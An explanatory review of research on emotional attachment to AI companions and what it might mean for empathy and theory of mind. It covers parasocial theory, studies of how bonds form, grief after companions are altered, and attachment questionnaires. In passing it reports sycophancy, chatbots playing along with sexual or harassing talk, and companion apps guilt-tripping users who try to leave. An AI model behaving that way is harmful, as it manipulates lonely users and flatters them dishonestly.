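# Emotional attachment to AI companions and its effects on empathy and theory of mind

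## What a one-sided bond with a chatbot is, and what it might change

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell chatbots for that purpose. People use ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, mostly for practical tasks such as writing, coding and looking things up, but someone who talks to it about a divorce every night is also using it as a companion. Some users feel close to the chatbot, turn to it for comfort and grieve when a company alters it or shuts it down. Psychologists call this kind of bond an attachment.

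How such a bond affects a person's dealings with other people is disputed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes both sides. Critics warn that chatbots give the pleasures of company without its demands, and that people who get used to this could lose social skills and become unhealthily dependent on chatbots. Defenders think a chatbot can provide some of the benefits of a human relationship and might even help preserve those skills. Much of the argument depends on empathy, a word that covers several different abilities and habits.

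### How software comes to seem like a partner

People confided in chatbots long before the current ones. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and rephrasing it. Users reported feeling that it understood them and asked for time alone with it.

Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce a likely reply. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, describes how developers then train the model to follow instructions, train it to behave safely, and finally build it into a product with its own scripts and memory. Training on human preferences can make a model more supportive and deferential. It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's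 views and actions whether or not they merit it.

The features built around a text generator do much to make it seem like a person. A persona supplies a name, a face, a voice and perhaps a backstory. Memory lets one conversation pick up where the last one stopped. A chatbot can ask how a job interview went because the software stored a note about it, whereas the same question from a person usually means they were thinking about you. Memory was still a weak point when Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025. They expected the technology to improve soon, but described Replika users who had to keep re-teaching the chatbot their names and interests.

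Friends are sometimes asleep, at work or having a bad week. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Tool or Companion?* that a chatbot is available at all hours with no limit on use, and argue that this easily fosters dependence. Companies also have a commercial reason to want long conversations. Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce, which has talked with more than 660 million users since its launch, by the average number of conversational turns per session. According to Smith and colleagues, that average rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

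All of this encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to nonhuman things. Li and colleagues note that users may implicitly attribute a mind to a chatbot even when they know it is artificial. They also cite an experiment in which judges talked with a person and a machine and had to pick the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a persona, in 73% of conversations. Such tests often last about five minutes, though, while a companion relationship can run for months, so the result is stronger evidence about first impressions than about how users see a chatbot after long use.

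### Is the bond "parasocial"?

A one-sided bond is usually called para-social, a term from the study of broadcasting. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl used it in 1956 when they tried to explain why audiences felt they knew the people on their screens. They wrote that radio, television and film "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in Spiegel, *The Phenomenology of Parasocial Relations and Loneliness*). A television host, for example, talks to the camera at the same hour every week as though to one person. The viewer learns the host's jokes and moods and may come to feel real affection, but the host doesn't know that this viewer exists.

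Horton and Wohl described a viewer's encounter with a performer as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". The viewer's sense of familiarity could grow with each episode, but the two could never change the relationship together, and the viewer could leave at any time without owing anything. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, the feeling of contact during a single broadcast, from a parasocial relationship, the bond that lasts after the broadcast ends.

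Some of this carries over easily to chatbots, which have no stake in how the relationship goes. Smith and colleagues compared human-chatbot relationships with the criteria psychologists use for close human ones, in which two people influence each other strongly, often, over a long time and across many kinds of activity. Chatbots did fairly well on frequency and duration but worst on mutual influence. A user's words change what the chatbot writes next but not the underlying model, and the chatbot has no needs for the user to notice or make sacrifices for. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe the same imbalance, in which the user discloses and the system responds without being vulnerable or accountable itself.

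Unlike a television host, who cannot reply to a viewer at home, an AI agent can "talk back" (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025), and that makes people more likely to treat it socially.

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, thinks this difference is large enough that researchers should stop using the label for chatbots. Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's move depends on the other's, which doesn't require the parties to be human, equal or capable of intentions. Chatbots meet this definition, since each reply depends on what the user just wrote. Banks also finds that Horton and Wohl's other criteria don't fit chatbots either. The user steers the conversation as much as the software does, many chatbots adapt to their users over time, and users put in effort, work through difficulties and feel responsible for keeping the chatbot going.

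Banks answers three likely objections. The first is that the relationship is unequal. Banks replies that parents and small children are unequal too, and nobody calls that parasocial. The second is that the chatbot's personality is a fiction. Banks answers that users generally know they are talking to a machine and take it into account, and that we have no direct access to anyone's mind anyway. The third is that users project feelings onto something that has none. Banks responds that people do this with their dogs, and we still count life with a dog as social.

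This is a good case against treating a chatbot like a television, but a weaker guide to what the bond might do to empathy. Banks calls the definition of reciprocity "admittedly minimalist", and it deliberately leaves out understanding and obligation, which matter most here. The dog is also an awkward example. An owner who misreads a dog's hunger, illness or distress at being left alone will make it miserable, whereas a user who misreads a chatbot hurts nobody, on the usual assumption that it has no feelings.

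Other researchers disagree about whether to call these bonds "parasocial". Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the research, found that it tends to misconstrue the concept when applying it to AI, and wants scholars to use the word only as intended. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) still applies the word to personalised agents that respond, remember and adapt, on the grounds that the core of the idea survives: a person grants social standing to something that they know is not reciprocating in kind. Fabes (2026), in *Synthetic resonance*, proposes a new term for interaction that feels like a relationship although only one party experiences anything. Ordinary usage has already extended "parasocial" to AI. Cambridge Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025, and its definition includes a connection with an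 artificial intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025).

Much of the disagreement over the word "parasocial" is about which part of the relationship it describes. A person and a chatbot both take part in the conversation, but only the person cares about the other. "Parasocial relationship" is a usable term for a lasting bond with a figure that does not know or care about the person in return, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the figure cannot reply.

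### Empathy and theory of mind

Suppose Ana texts Ben an hour before dinner to say she can't face going out. If Ben's mood sinks a little with hers, he is showing affective empathy, which means sharing another person's feeling. If he understands that she is worn out and embarrassed about cancelling, without feeling that way himself, he is showing cognitive empathy. If he cares that she is having a bad night and wants to help, he is showing empathic concern.

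Theory of mind is the broader ability to work out what other people believe, want, intend or feel. Suppose Ana cancels dinner with a short message when Ben is already at the restaurant. She thinks he is still at home, so she assumes cancelling will barely inconvenience him. To see that her message is not rude, Ben has to keep in mind that she believes something he knows is false. This kind of puzzle is a classic test of theory of mind, and children do not usually pass the standard version before the age of four or five. Perspective-taking is the act of considering a situation as someone else sees it, as Ben does when he sets aside his annoyance for a moment and thinks about the evening from Ana's point of view.

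Researchers do not agree on these terms. In *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019) propose using "empathy" only for shared feeling. They treat cognitive empathy, perspective-taking and theory of mind as names for a separate capacity to represent what is in someone else's mind. They distinguish the two because they rely on largely different brain networks, and because older adults do worse than younger ones on theory of mind tasks but share feelings about as readily. People who are strong in one are not necessarily strong in the other, and in very emotional situations shared feeling can get in the way of working out what someone thinks. Understanding others also doesn't guarantee kindness, since people can use it to manipulate them.

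Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, questioned 246 US adults as they went about their days and found that sharing emotion, taking a perspective and feeling compassion typically occurred together. Participants reported about nine opportunities to empathize per day. They mostly empathized with people very close to them, and they empathized with good feelings three times as often as with bad ones.

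### Four things "less empathy" can mean

If someone says that chatbots are making Ben less empathetic, they could mean any of four things.

| What has fallen | Ben and the cancelled dinner | What a study would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | He tries to work out how Ana feels and can't | Lower scores on a test when he is trying his best |
| Willingness | He could work it out but doesn't bother | He avoids empathy when given a free choice |
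| Practice | He has handled few such moments lately | Fewer attempts at empathy over weeks or months |
| Occasion | He spends his evenings with a chatbot, so there was no dinner to cancel | Fewer encounters that call for empathy |

The capacity to empathize is easy to confuse with the willingness to do so, because a lack of either looks much the same from the outside. For example, Stietz and colleagues describe an experiment in which narcissistic people, who tend to show little empathy, felt ordinary amounts of it when they were told to put themselves in a suffering person's place.

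*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) measured people's willingness to empathize separately from their ability to do so. Participants saw photographs of children and chose 40 times between two decks of cards. One deck told them to focus on what the child was feeling, and the other told them to describe what the child looked like. In a second version, they chose between imagining another person's reaction to a picture and reporting their own. Participants picked the empathy deck 45% of the time in the first version and 36% in the second, and how often a person chose empathy in one version was almost unrelated to how often they chose it in the other. The study compared 21 patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in recognizing fear, with 22 patients who had damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people. Earlier research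 had found that amygdala damage makes it harder to identify other people's emotions, yet these patients chose empathy about as often as the other two groups. The groups are small, but the result shows why a low score on a test of ability should not be taken as a sign of low willingness, or vice versa.

Studies need to count opportunities to empathize separately from empathy itself. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* describes one way to do this. An app asked people seven times a day for a week whether they had had an opportunity to empathize in the last 15 minutes. Only those who said yes were then asked whether they had felt empathy. Without the first question, someone who spent the week alone at home would look the same in the data as someone who had opportunities to empathize but felt indifferent.

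Practice links the other three meanings. If Ben sees fewer people, or stops making the effort, he practises less, and in time his capacity might suffer. It might also hold up, as many abilities do after a period of little use. Studies of AI companions have measured loneliness, satisfaction and time spent with others more often than capacity for empathy before and after long use. A finding that heavy users see their friends less would show that they have fewer occasions for empathy, but showing that they had lost capacity would take separate evidence.

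### Three research terms

A standardized effect expresses a difference (d) or an association (β) in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread, so that studies with different scales can be compared. In the second version of the card task, for example, healthy participants chose empathy 40% of the time, where indifference between the decks would give 50%. Scheffer and colleagues report that gap as a d of −0.71, or about seven tenths of a standard deviation. Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the groups differ at the start only by chance and a later difference between them can be attributed to the chatbot. Preregistration means that researchers put their predictions and planned analyses on record in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as something they had predicted.

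## How the bond forms: interviews, conversation records and first weeks of use

A bond with a chatbot usually forms in steps. Someone tries the software, tells it something personal and gets a reply that makes them feel heard. They start to treat the chatbot as if it were a person, and talking to it becomes a habit. If a company then alters the chatbot or closes it down, they may grieve. The steps can overlap, and many people never get past the first. Researchers have pieced this sequence together from interviews, surveys, saved chats and short experiments, because no single method covers all of it.

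### First use and first confidences

Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users during the COVID-19 pandemic for *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (2022). Most said they had downloaded the app because they were lonely and wanted someone to talk to. One worked the opposite shift from his wife, so he had nobody to talk to when he got home. Another was ill with no family nearby, and two had just been through breakups.

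Other people become attached to an AI without meaning to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often starts as a by-product of practical work with a general-purpose assistant. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who will receive it, and get a sympathetic answer. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, which also tend to start with a shared task. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which suggests that many members had not set out to find one. That evidence comes from members' own accounts, and people may find it easier to tell strangers that the relationship just happened than to admit they were lonely.

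Social penetration theory, an older account of human friendship, holds that people grow closer by talking repeatedly and revealing more each time. Xie and Pentina describe two early studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether this works with a chatbot. Croes and Antheunis asked people to talk repeatedly with Mitsuku, a web chatbot, and every measure of the relationship went down. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika, a more advanced chatbot, and described a relationship that passed through exploratory, affective and stable stages. The studies differed in their participants as well as their software. Croes and Antheunis recruited people and then gave them a chatbot, whereas Skjuve's interviewees were already Replika users, so anyone who had tried the app and got bored was unlikely to be interviewed.

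### Replies that make people feel heard

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examines what chatbots write to people, using more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users posted to Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The researchers used one AI model to extract the text and another to score each message for eight emotions, including joy, sadness and anger.

The chatbots' replies tended to match the user's mood. The match was closest for joy and love, about half as close for sadness and weaker still for anger. When a user's message suddenly turned very emotional, the reply was more emotional than that chatbot's average. The chatbots also expressed more joy and optimism than the users, and less anger and disgust. Mirroring helps build trust and intimacy between people, and Chu and colleagues think it produces an illusion of intimacy with chatbots.

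Some of the emotional matching probably occurs because almost any sensible reply to good news sounds happy. Chu and colleagues showed that emotions matched more closely in real conversations than in randomly paired ones, but they had no conversations between people for comparison, so a friend might mirror a user's emotions as much as a chatbot does, or more. They also didn't measure whether the people who posted the screenshots felt attached.

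The chatbots also matched users' tone in more troubling exchanges. They played along roughly 60–70% of the time when users turned sexual or violent, and about 45% of the time when users harassed them. These percentages are rough, because the automated labels agreed with human ones in only 61% of the cases that people checked. They also come from chats that users chose to post on Reddit. The typical screenshot held five messages, and more than a quarter of the conversations contained extreme content. Longer, ordinary conversations, such as half an hour about someone's day at work, may matter more to a relationship but are rarely posted.

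The experiment in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by assigning people to chat. For five evenings, 52 students at a university in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes. For another five evenings they wrote a journal instead, and the order was random. They rated the technology's empathy at 68 out of 100 after the week of chatting and 52 after the week of journaling (d = 0.74). Their trust in AI (3.30 and 3.25 out of 5) and their dependence on it (2.66 and 2.61) were almost the same in both weeks.

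Chatting for a few minutes a night made ChatGPT seem more understanding to students, but it didn't make them trust or need it more. The "empathy" score is a rating of the software, not a measure of the students' own empathy. Ho and colleagues took no measurements before the experiment began, so they could only compare the chatting week with the journaling week, when students had no fresh conversation to judge. Self-esteem was slightly lower after chatting than after journaling, but this was the only difference among ten extra measures and could easily be due to chance.

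### Seeing someone in the software

Feeling understood by a chatbot can give people the sense that someone is there. After their week of chatting, the students in Ho's study rated the technology as more alive (d = 0.33), though not clearly more humanlike. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may come to see a chatbot as its own kind of living thing rather than an imitation human.

Heavy users often become deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it has "real" human qualities such as sentience. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern from a survey of 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviews with 30. Participants liked some humanlike things about the chatbot, such as its emotional tone, but they also liked that it was always available and never ran out of patience, which no person can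 offer. Telling users that a chatbot isn't sentient may therefore do little to weaken their attachment, because many don't believe it is.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. *How AI Companionship Develops*, by Hwang, Li, Anthis and Noh, tested which perceptions are associated with attachment by surveying 303 US adults who used Replika or Character.AI. When the researchers analyzed all the users' impressions of their companion together, only perceived agency was consistently associated with feeling that they were with a friend. Users who felt this more strongly tended to be more engaged in the conversation, and more engaged users tended to be more attached and psychologically dependent. A chatbot's apparent capability and responsiveness may matter more than whether it seems to have feelings.

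Hwang and colleagues interpret these links as a sequence in which an impression of the chatbot leads to a feeling of company, then to more involved conversation, and finally to attachment. They tested 840 routes through their measures, and all were statistically significant except those that ran through the emotional tone of what users disclosed. But everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the data can't establish the order of the steps. When the researchers swapped the middle two, about half of the routes still held. Someone who adores their companion will probably rate it highly on nearly everything, and that alone would link most of the measures. If emotional tone makes no reliable difference, people may become attached without confiding their troubles, and a lot of enjoyable chat might be enough.

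### Four weeks with a new chatbot

Hwang and colleagues then gave some of the same people a new chatbot, "Study Bot". It had a plain text window and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with brief instructions to act as an AI companion, listen, and keep its replies short. It received the text of earlier sessions, so it could refer back to them. The researchers invited 139 people who had provided proof of using their own companion over time, and 110 completed the first session. They talked to Study Bot once a week for four weeks and rated it on the scales they had already used for their own companions.

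| Gap between own companion and Study Bot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Seems able to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Seems able to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Would be troubled to lose it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A positive number means that participants rated their own companion higher. On many measures, they rated Study Bot close to their own companion at first, lower in the second week, and close again from the third. By the fourth week, the gap in attachment was too small to distinguish from chance. People's ratings of their own companion also predicted their ratings of Study Bot, which suggests that they carried their expectations over to it. Perhaps they judged Study Bot generously at first, noticed in the second week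 what it lacked, and then got used to it.

The measures in the last three rows barely changed. After a month participants still thought Study Bot less able to feel, had a much less intense relationship with it, and expected to be less troubled by losing it. The intensity scale included statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", so lower scores after four short chats aren't surprising. Hwang and colleagues projected that most of the converging measures would match after a few more sessions, but they based this on only four data points. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and if the least impressed dropped out first, their absence would explain part of the recovery.

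All of these people already had an AI companion, so the study shows how quickly experienced users warm to a new chatbot. People who have never talked to one could take much longer.

### Habit, and the trouble with saying goodbye

People who use AI companions more tend to be more attached to them. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 users in mainland China and found a fairly strong association between how often people used the app and how attached they felt (β = 0.44). They interpret this as frequent use producing attachment. But attachment could also lead people to use the app more often, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeated surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which questioned Character.AI users about a year apart, are better suited to doing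 so.

Shi and colleagues expect the habit of turning to a chatbot to reinforce itself. A good experience raises people's opinion of what the chatbot can do for them, so they go back to it the next time they are upset, and turning to friends seems like more trouble by comparison.

Some companies also make it harder to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Many apps manipulated users emotionally, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. Users who got these replies stayed longer and wrote more, in some cases up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as they otherwise would have. Time spent in an app is therefore a poor measure of affection for it, since some of that time comes from people who were trying to log off.

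### Four markers of attachment

John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between small children and their parents. A frightened child wants the parent near, calms down when the parent responds, and then goes back to playing. Later psychologists applied the theory to friends and romantic partners. They look for four markers:

- **Seeking closeness:** the person tries to stay near the figure or in touch with it.
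- **Safe haven:** they turn to it for comfort when upset.
- **Secure base:** they draw enough confidence from it to try things elsewhere.
- **Separation distress:** they suffer when they lose it or can't reach it.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Xie and Pentina looked for the same signs in 14 interviews. Nine interviewees reported some attachment, and four of those nine called themselves deeply attached or even addicted. Amount of use was a poor predictor of attachment. One man had two Replikas, both at a high level in the app, but felt nothing for either because they were "merely programs".

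People can easily seek closeness with a companion that is on their phone. Interviewees talked to Replika before bed or on their lunch break, and a few kept it open beside them while they worked. Some conversations lasted for hours. This pattern alone could be habit, since people also check their email at lunch and before bed. Ratings of emotional closeness are better evidence of a bond. In one study that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

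The interviews support the safe haven marker well. People said they turned to Replika when they were anxious, bored or lonely, and some used it to calm down before sleep. They described it as loyal and thought it would never betray them.

Of the four, secure base has the weakest support and matters most for other relationships. A companion that worked as a secure base would help people return to their friends with more confidence. Some interviewees said that talking to Replika had encouraged them to be more open with friends and less judgmental. Xie and Pentina's other main example is a man who felt moved to explore the capabilities of AI further, which shows little engagement with the wider world. They first describe this evidence as "some", but later in the same paper they conclude that Replika was a secure base for most of the interviewees.

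Evidence for separation distress came mostly from hypothetical questions. Xie and Pentina asked people how they would react if they had to stop using their AI companion, and the attached ones expected to be "really sad" or to miss the conversations. People do not always predict their feelings well, so actual losses are a better test.

Many interviewees also comforted the chatbot when it apologized for a mistake and cheered it up when it "felt" sad, although they knew it was a program. De Freitas considers this risky because users who feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings will find it harder to leave. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) studied users' reports about Replika and found that the features that helped people could also harm them, in ways that resembled dysfunctional human relationships. Caring for a chatbot is also an odd way to practice empathy,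 since a wrong guess about what it needs harms no one.

Xie and Pentina found most of their interviewees by messaging 42 people who had recently posted more than once in a Reddit forum for Replika fans. Twelve agreed to talk. People who post repeatedly about an app and volunteer to discuss it for an hour are likely to be fonder of it than most, so nine out of 14 can't be taken as the rate among users generally. The researchers also chose attachment theory after seeing what the interviews contained, so the interviews illustrate the theory but don't really test it. They do show that some people's relationships with Replika look a good deal like attachment.

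### When the companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika's developer cut back the app's erotic and romantic content, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. "It's hurting like hell," one wrote in a post quoted in *Me and My Bot* (2026). In a post reproduced in *Technically Love* (2026), another user complained that a "safe zone rated PG-13 Replika" had replaced the old one. Milder cases had occurred before. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees spoke of "post-update blues" and said of the chatbot that "it doesn't recognize you anymore".

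General-purpose assistants can provoke the same reaction. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back and worked on making its successor, GPT-5, warmer, as Manoli and colleagues recount.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, reviewed 14 studies of how users react to updates, new content filters and shutdowns. Users described separation distress, depressive symptoms and isolation, and often spoke of the loss as a death. An altered companion may be especially confusing because it has the same name but no longer seems to be the character the user knew. Grieving users also get little sympathy, since many people don't see what there is to grieve.

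Some users exported old conversations, wrote down their lost companion's personality traits and used them to recreate it on another platform. Others avoided chatbots altogether. Both responses suggest attachment to a particular character, because someone who only missed the habit of talking to a chatbot could have opened a different one. This fits the finding that Hwang's participants took to Study Bot fairly quickly but did not come to see it as irreplaceable.

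How often this happens is unknown. The review included only studies of dependence or grief after a companion was altered or lost, so it mostly leaves out users who were not distressed. Forum posts mostly leave them out too, and also mix grief with the anger of customers who lost a feature they had paid for. Some bonds end without any distress. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees had felt close to his Replika during the pandemic, but when he could see people again he found its replies "annoying" and became indifferent and rude to it.

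### Who forms these bonds, and how many people do

Chu and colleagues describe the people in AI companion forums as disproportionately young, male and inclined to cope badly with stress. They inferred this from the other forums that members used, rather than by asking members their age or how they coped. To gauge coping, for example, they measured whether a forum's membership looked more like that of a forum for people struggling with alcoholism or one for people in recovery. Of the links between AI companion forums and other communities, 41% led to mental health forums and 25% to forums about human relationships.

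That suggests many members were having a hard time. The rest of the portrait doesn't match the surveys very well. Hwang's sample was 52% women, with an average age of 35, and the Replika users surveyed by Manoli and colleagues were 43% women, with an average age of 39. Those samples aren't representative either, since they came from a paid survey site and, in Manoli's case, from social media as well. But people who post on Reddit about their companion may be rather different from companion users in general.

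Company records can avoid the bias that comes from studying only volunteers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, no human read them. Automated classifiers looked for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of voice mode users with the heaviest voice users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 on at least one day.

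Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Of the 4,076 people who replied to a survey by Phang and colleagues, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users. Heavy users were just slightly more likely than others to consider it one.

The emphasis on voice probably makes ChatGPT use look more emotional than it is. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. Speaking aloud may bring out feelings, or people who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak. Researchers also can't tell from the records what a conversation meant to the person having it, and a classifier will miss someone who is deeply attached but mostly chats about everyday topics such as football.

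These data are from late 2024. In more recent figures gathered by Shi and colleagues, emotional support accounts for about 3% of interactions with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, while around 25% of users in a nationally representative US survey said they had turned to AI for it. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of conversations, while the second is a share of users and includes anyone who has sought support from AI, whether once after a bad day or every night.

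## How attachment, empathy and theory of mind are measured

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure how attached people are to a chatbot and whether they have become worse at empathizing with and understanding others. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and the researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score. Some studies also use tests with right and wrong answers, and a few record what people do.

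A good measure is reliable (it gives consistent results) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Reliability is easier to achieve. For example, an adult's shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it is not a valid measure of empathy. Researchers often check validity using correlations. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, two scores rise together perfectly, at −1, one falls as the other rises, and at 0, there is no such pattern.

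### Parasocial scales made for television

The oldest scales for one-sided bonds come from research on broadcasting. In *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*, Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026) asked two samples of 500 US adults to think of a character from something they had watched, then gave them several of these scales. Participants gave all their answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

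Rubin and Perse's 1987 scale includes the statement that the character "makes me feel comfortable, as if I am with a friend". In Tukachinsky's 2011 scale, respondents imagine that the character is a real person and rate whether they would confide in that person or count on them in times of need. Hartmann and Goldhoorn's 2011 scale measures the feeling of contact while watching. It includes statements that the character "knew I was there" and "reacted to what I said or did".

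Rubin and Perse's parasocial interaction scale gives results more like those of a measure of lasting relationships. In one of Möri's samples, how much people shared a character's feelings correlated at 0.86 with both this scale and Tukachinsky's relationship scale, but at only 0.31 with Hartmann and Goldhoorn's interaction scale.

Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale is the hardest to apply to chatbots. The average scores in the two samples were 1.42 and 1.53, because few viewers feel that a television character can see them. A chatbot does react to what users say, so a user who agrees that it does is only describing the product accurately. The relationship scales transfer better, although they ask people to imagine confiding in a character, and some Replika users already confide in theirs every night.

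### Scales made for AI

Yang and Oshio (2025) adapted questionnaires about attachment to people and pets to create the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 to 7. Four measure attachment anxiety, a strong need for reassurance from the AI ("I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection"). The other three measure attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness ("I prefer not to be too close to AI"). Among 242 Chinese adults, the average was 2.26 for anxiety and 3.95 for avoidance. Scores were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between tests a month apart on both parts. Yang and Oshio validated only the Chinese version, and the English one is a translation.

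These scores describe a person's style of relating to AI, not how attached they are. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets and someone who feels secure with their Replika will both disagree with the anxiety statements. The spreadsheet user may also score high on avoidance because they have never wanted to be close to software. None of the statements is about losing the AI. Yang argues that people seldom fear that an AI will abandon them, but Replika's users learned in 2023 that a company can take a companion away.

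The scale also can't be used to infer how people relate to each other. Anxiety toward AI correlated at only 0.17 with anxiety toward people, and avoidance toward AI didn't correlate with avoidance toward people.

Before building the scale, Yang asked 56 people whether AI was among those they turned to in six situations, two for each of three functions of an attachment figure. AI counted as a safe haven for anyone who chose it in at least one of the two relevant situations, which 77% did. But 75% said they would count on it for advice and only 20% wanted to be with it when they were upset, so the 77% mostly reflects advice-seeking, which is weak evidence of attachment. The paper also reports that 75% used AI as a secure base, which can't be right. Only 16% and 39% chose AI in the two secure-base situations, so the combined figure could be at most 55%.

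Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, developed a newer questionnaire from interviews with 52 people who were emotionally involved with an AI. They turned these people's descriptions of their relationships into statements and tested them on 673 Chinese users with an average age of 23. The final version has 20 statements, rated from 1 to 5, in four groups: belief that the connection is genuine, anxiety about separation, confiding and sharing, and romantic intimacy. People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17.

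The scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's AI conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27), which is further evidence that hours of use are a poor measure of attachment.

The gap between the groups is less impressive than it looks, because someone who has just called an AI their romantic partner is likely to agree with statements about romance a minute later. Chen and colleagues also dropped every statement where agreement indicated a weaker bond, because those statements clustered together instead of with the rest. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will therefore get a high score.

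In one study, people with stronger bonds to their AI also reported more "AI-related flourishing" (r = 0.53). The study measured this with a well-being questionnaire, reworded so that respondents rated, for example, whether interacting with the AI made their life feel meaningful. The result shows that people who are fonder of their AI tend to think it does them good, but not that their lives are going better than other people's.

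### Dependence, compulsive use and fondness for a brand

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence in a four-week trial with 981 participants. It used the "craving" part of a questionnaire about dependence on other people, reworded to refer to a chatbot. These questions cover distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, but not whether it has replaced other sources of support. A separate questionnaire, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers compulsive use that harms other parts of life. A person can have one problem without the other, since someone might miss a chatbot badly without neglecting anything, or use it compulsively for work and feel nothing for it.

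After a week of use, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Averages this low have almost no room to fall, and a handful of people could cause a small rise. The researchers first measured both at the end of that week, so they had no scores from before the trial for comparison.

Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, in *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, adapted a 12-statement marketing scale of emotional attachment to brands by replacing "brand/product" with "ChatGPT". The scale covers affection, connection and passion, but people can be very fond of a brand without turning to it for comfort when someone dies. The scoring is also unclear. Twelve ratings from 1 to 7 should add up to between 12 and 84, but the paper reports totals from 9 to 70. The average total was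 about 22, so most participants can't have felt much attachment, however the researchers calculated the totals.

People can easily overstate their attachment on a questionnaire. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adds a measure of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers were about to shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. They also rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected to miss it. Staying to say goodbye takes time that people could spend on something else, so it is more convincing evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer. However, some people will stay out of politeness or curiosity, and others may leave a chatbot they like because they are in a hurry.

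### Loneliness and time with people

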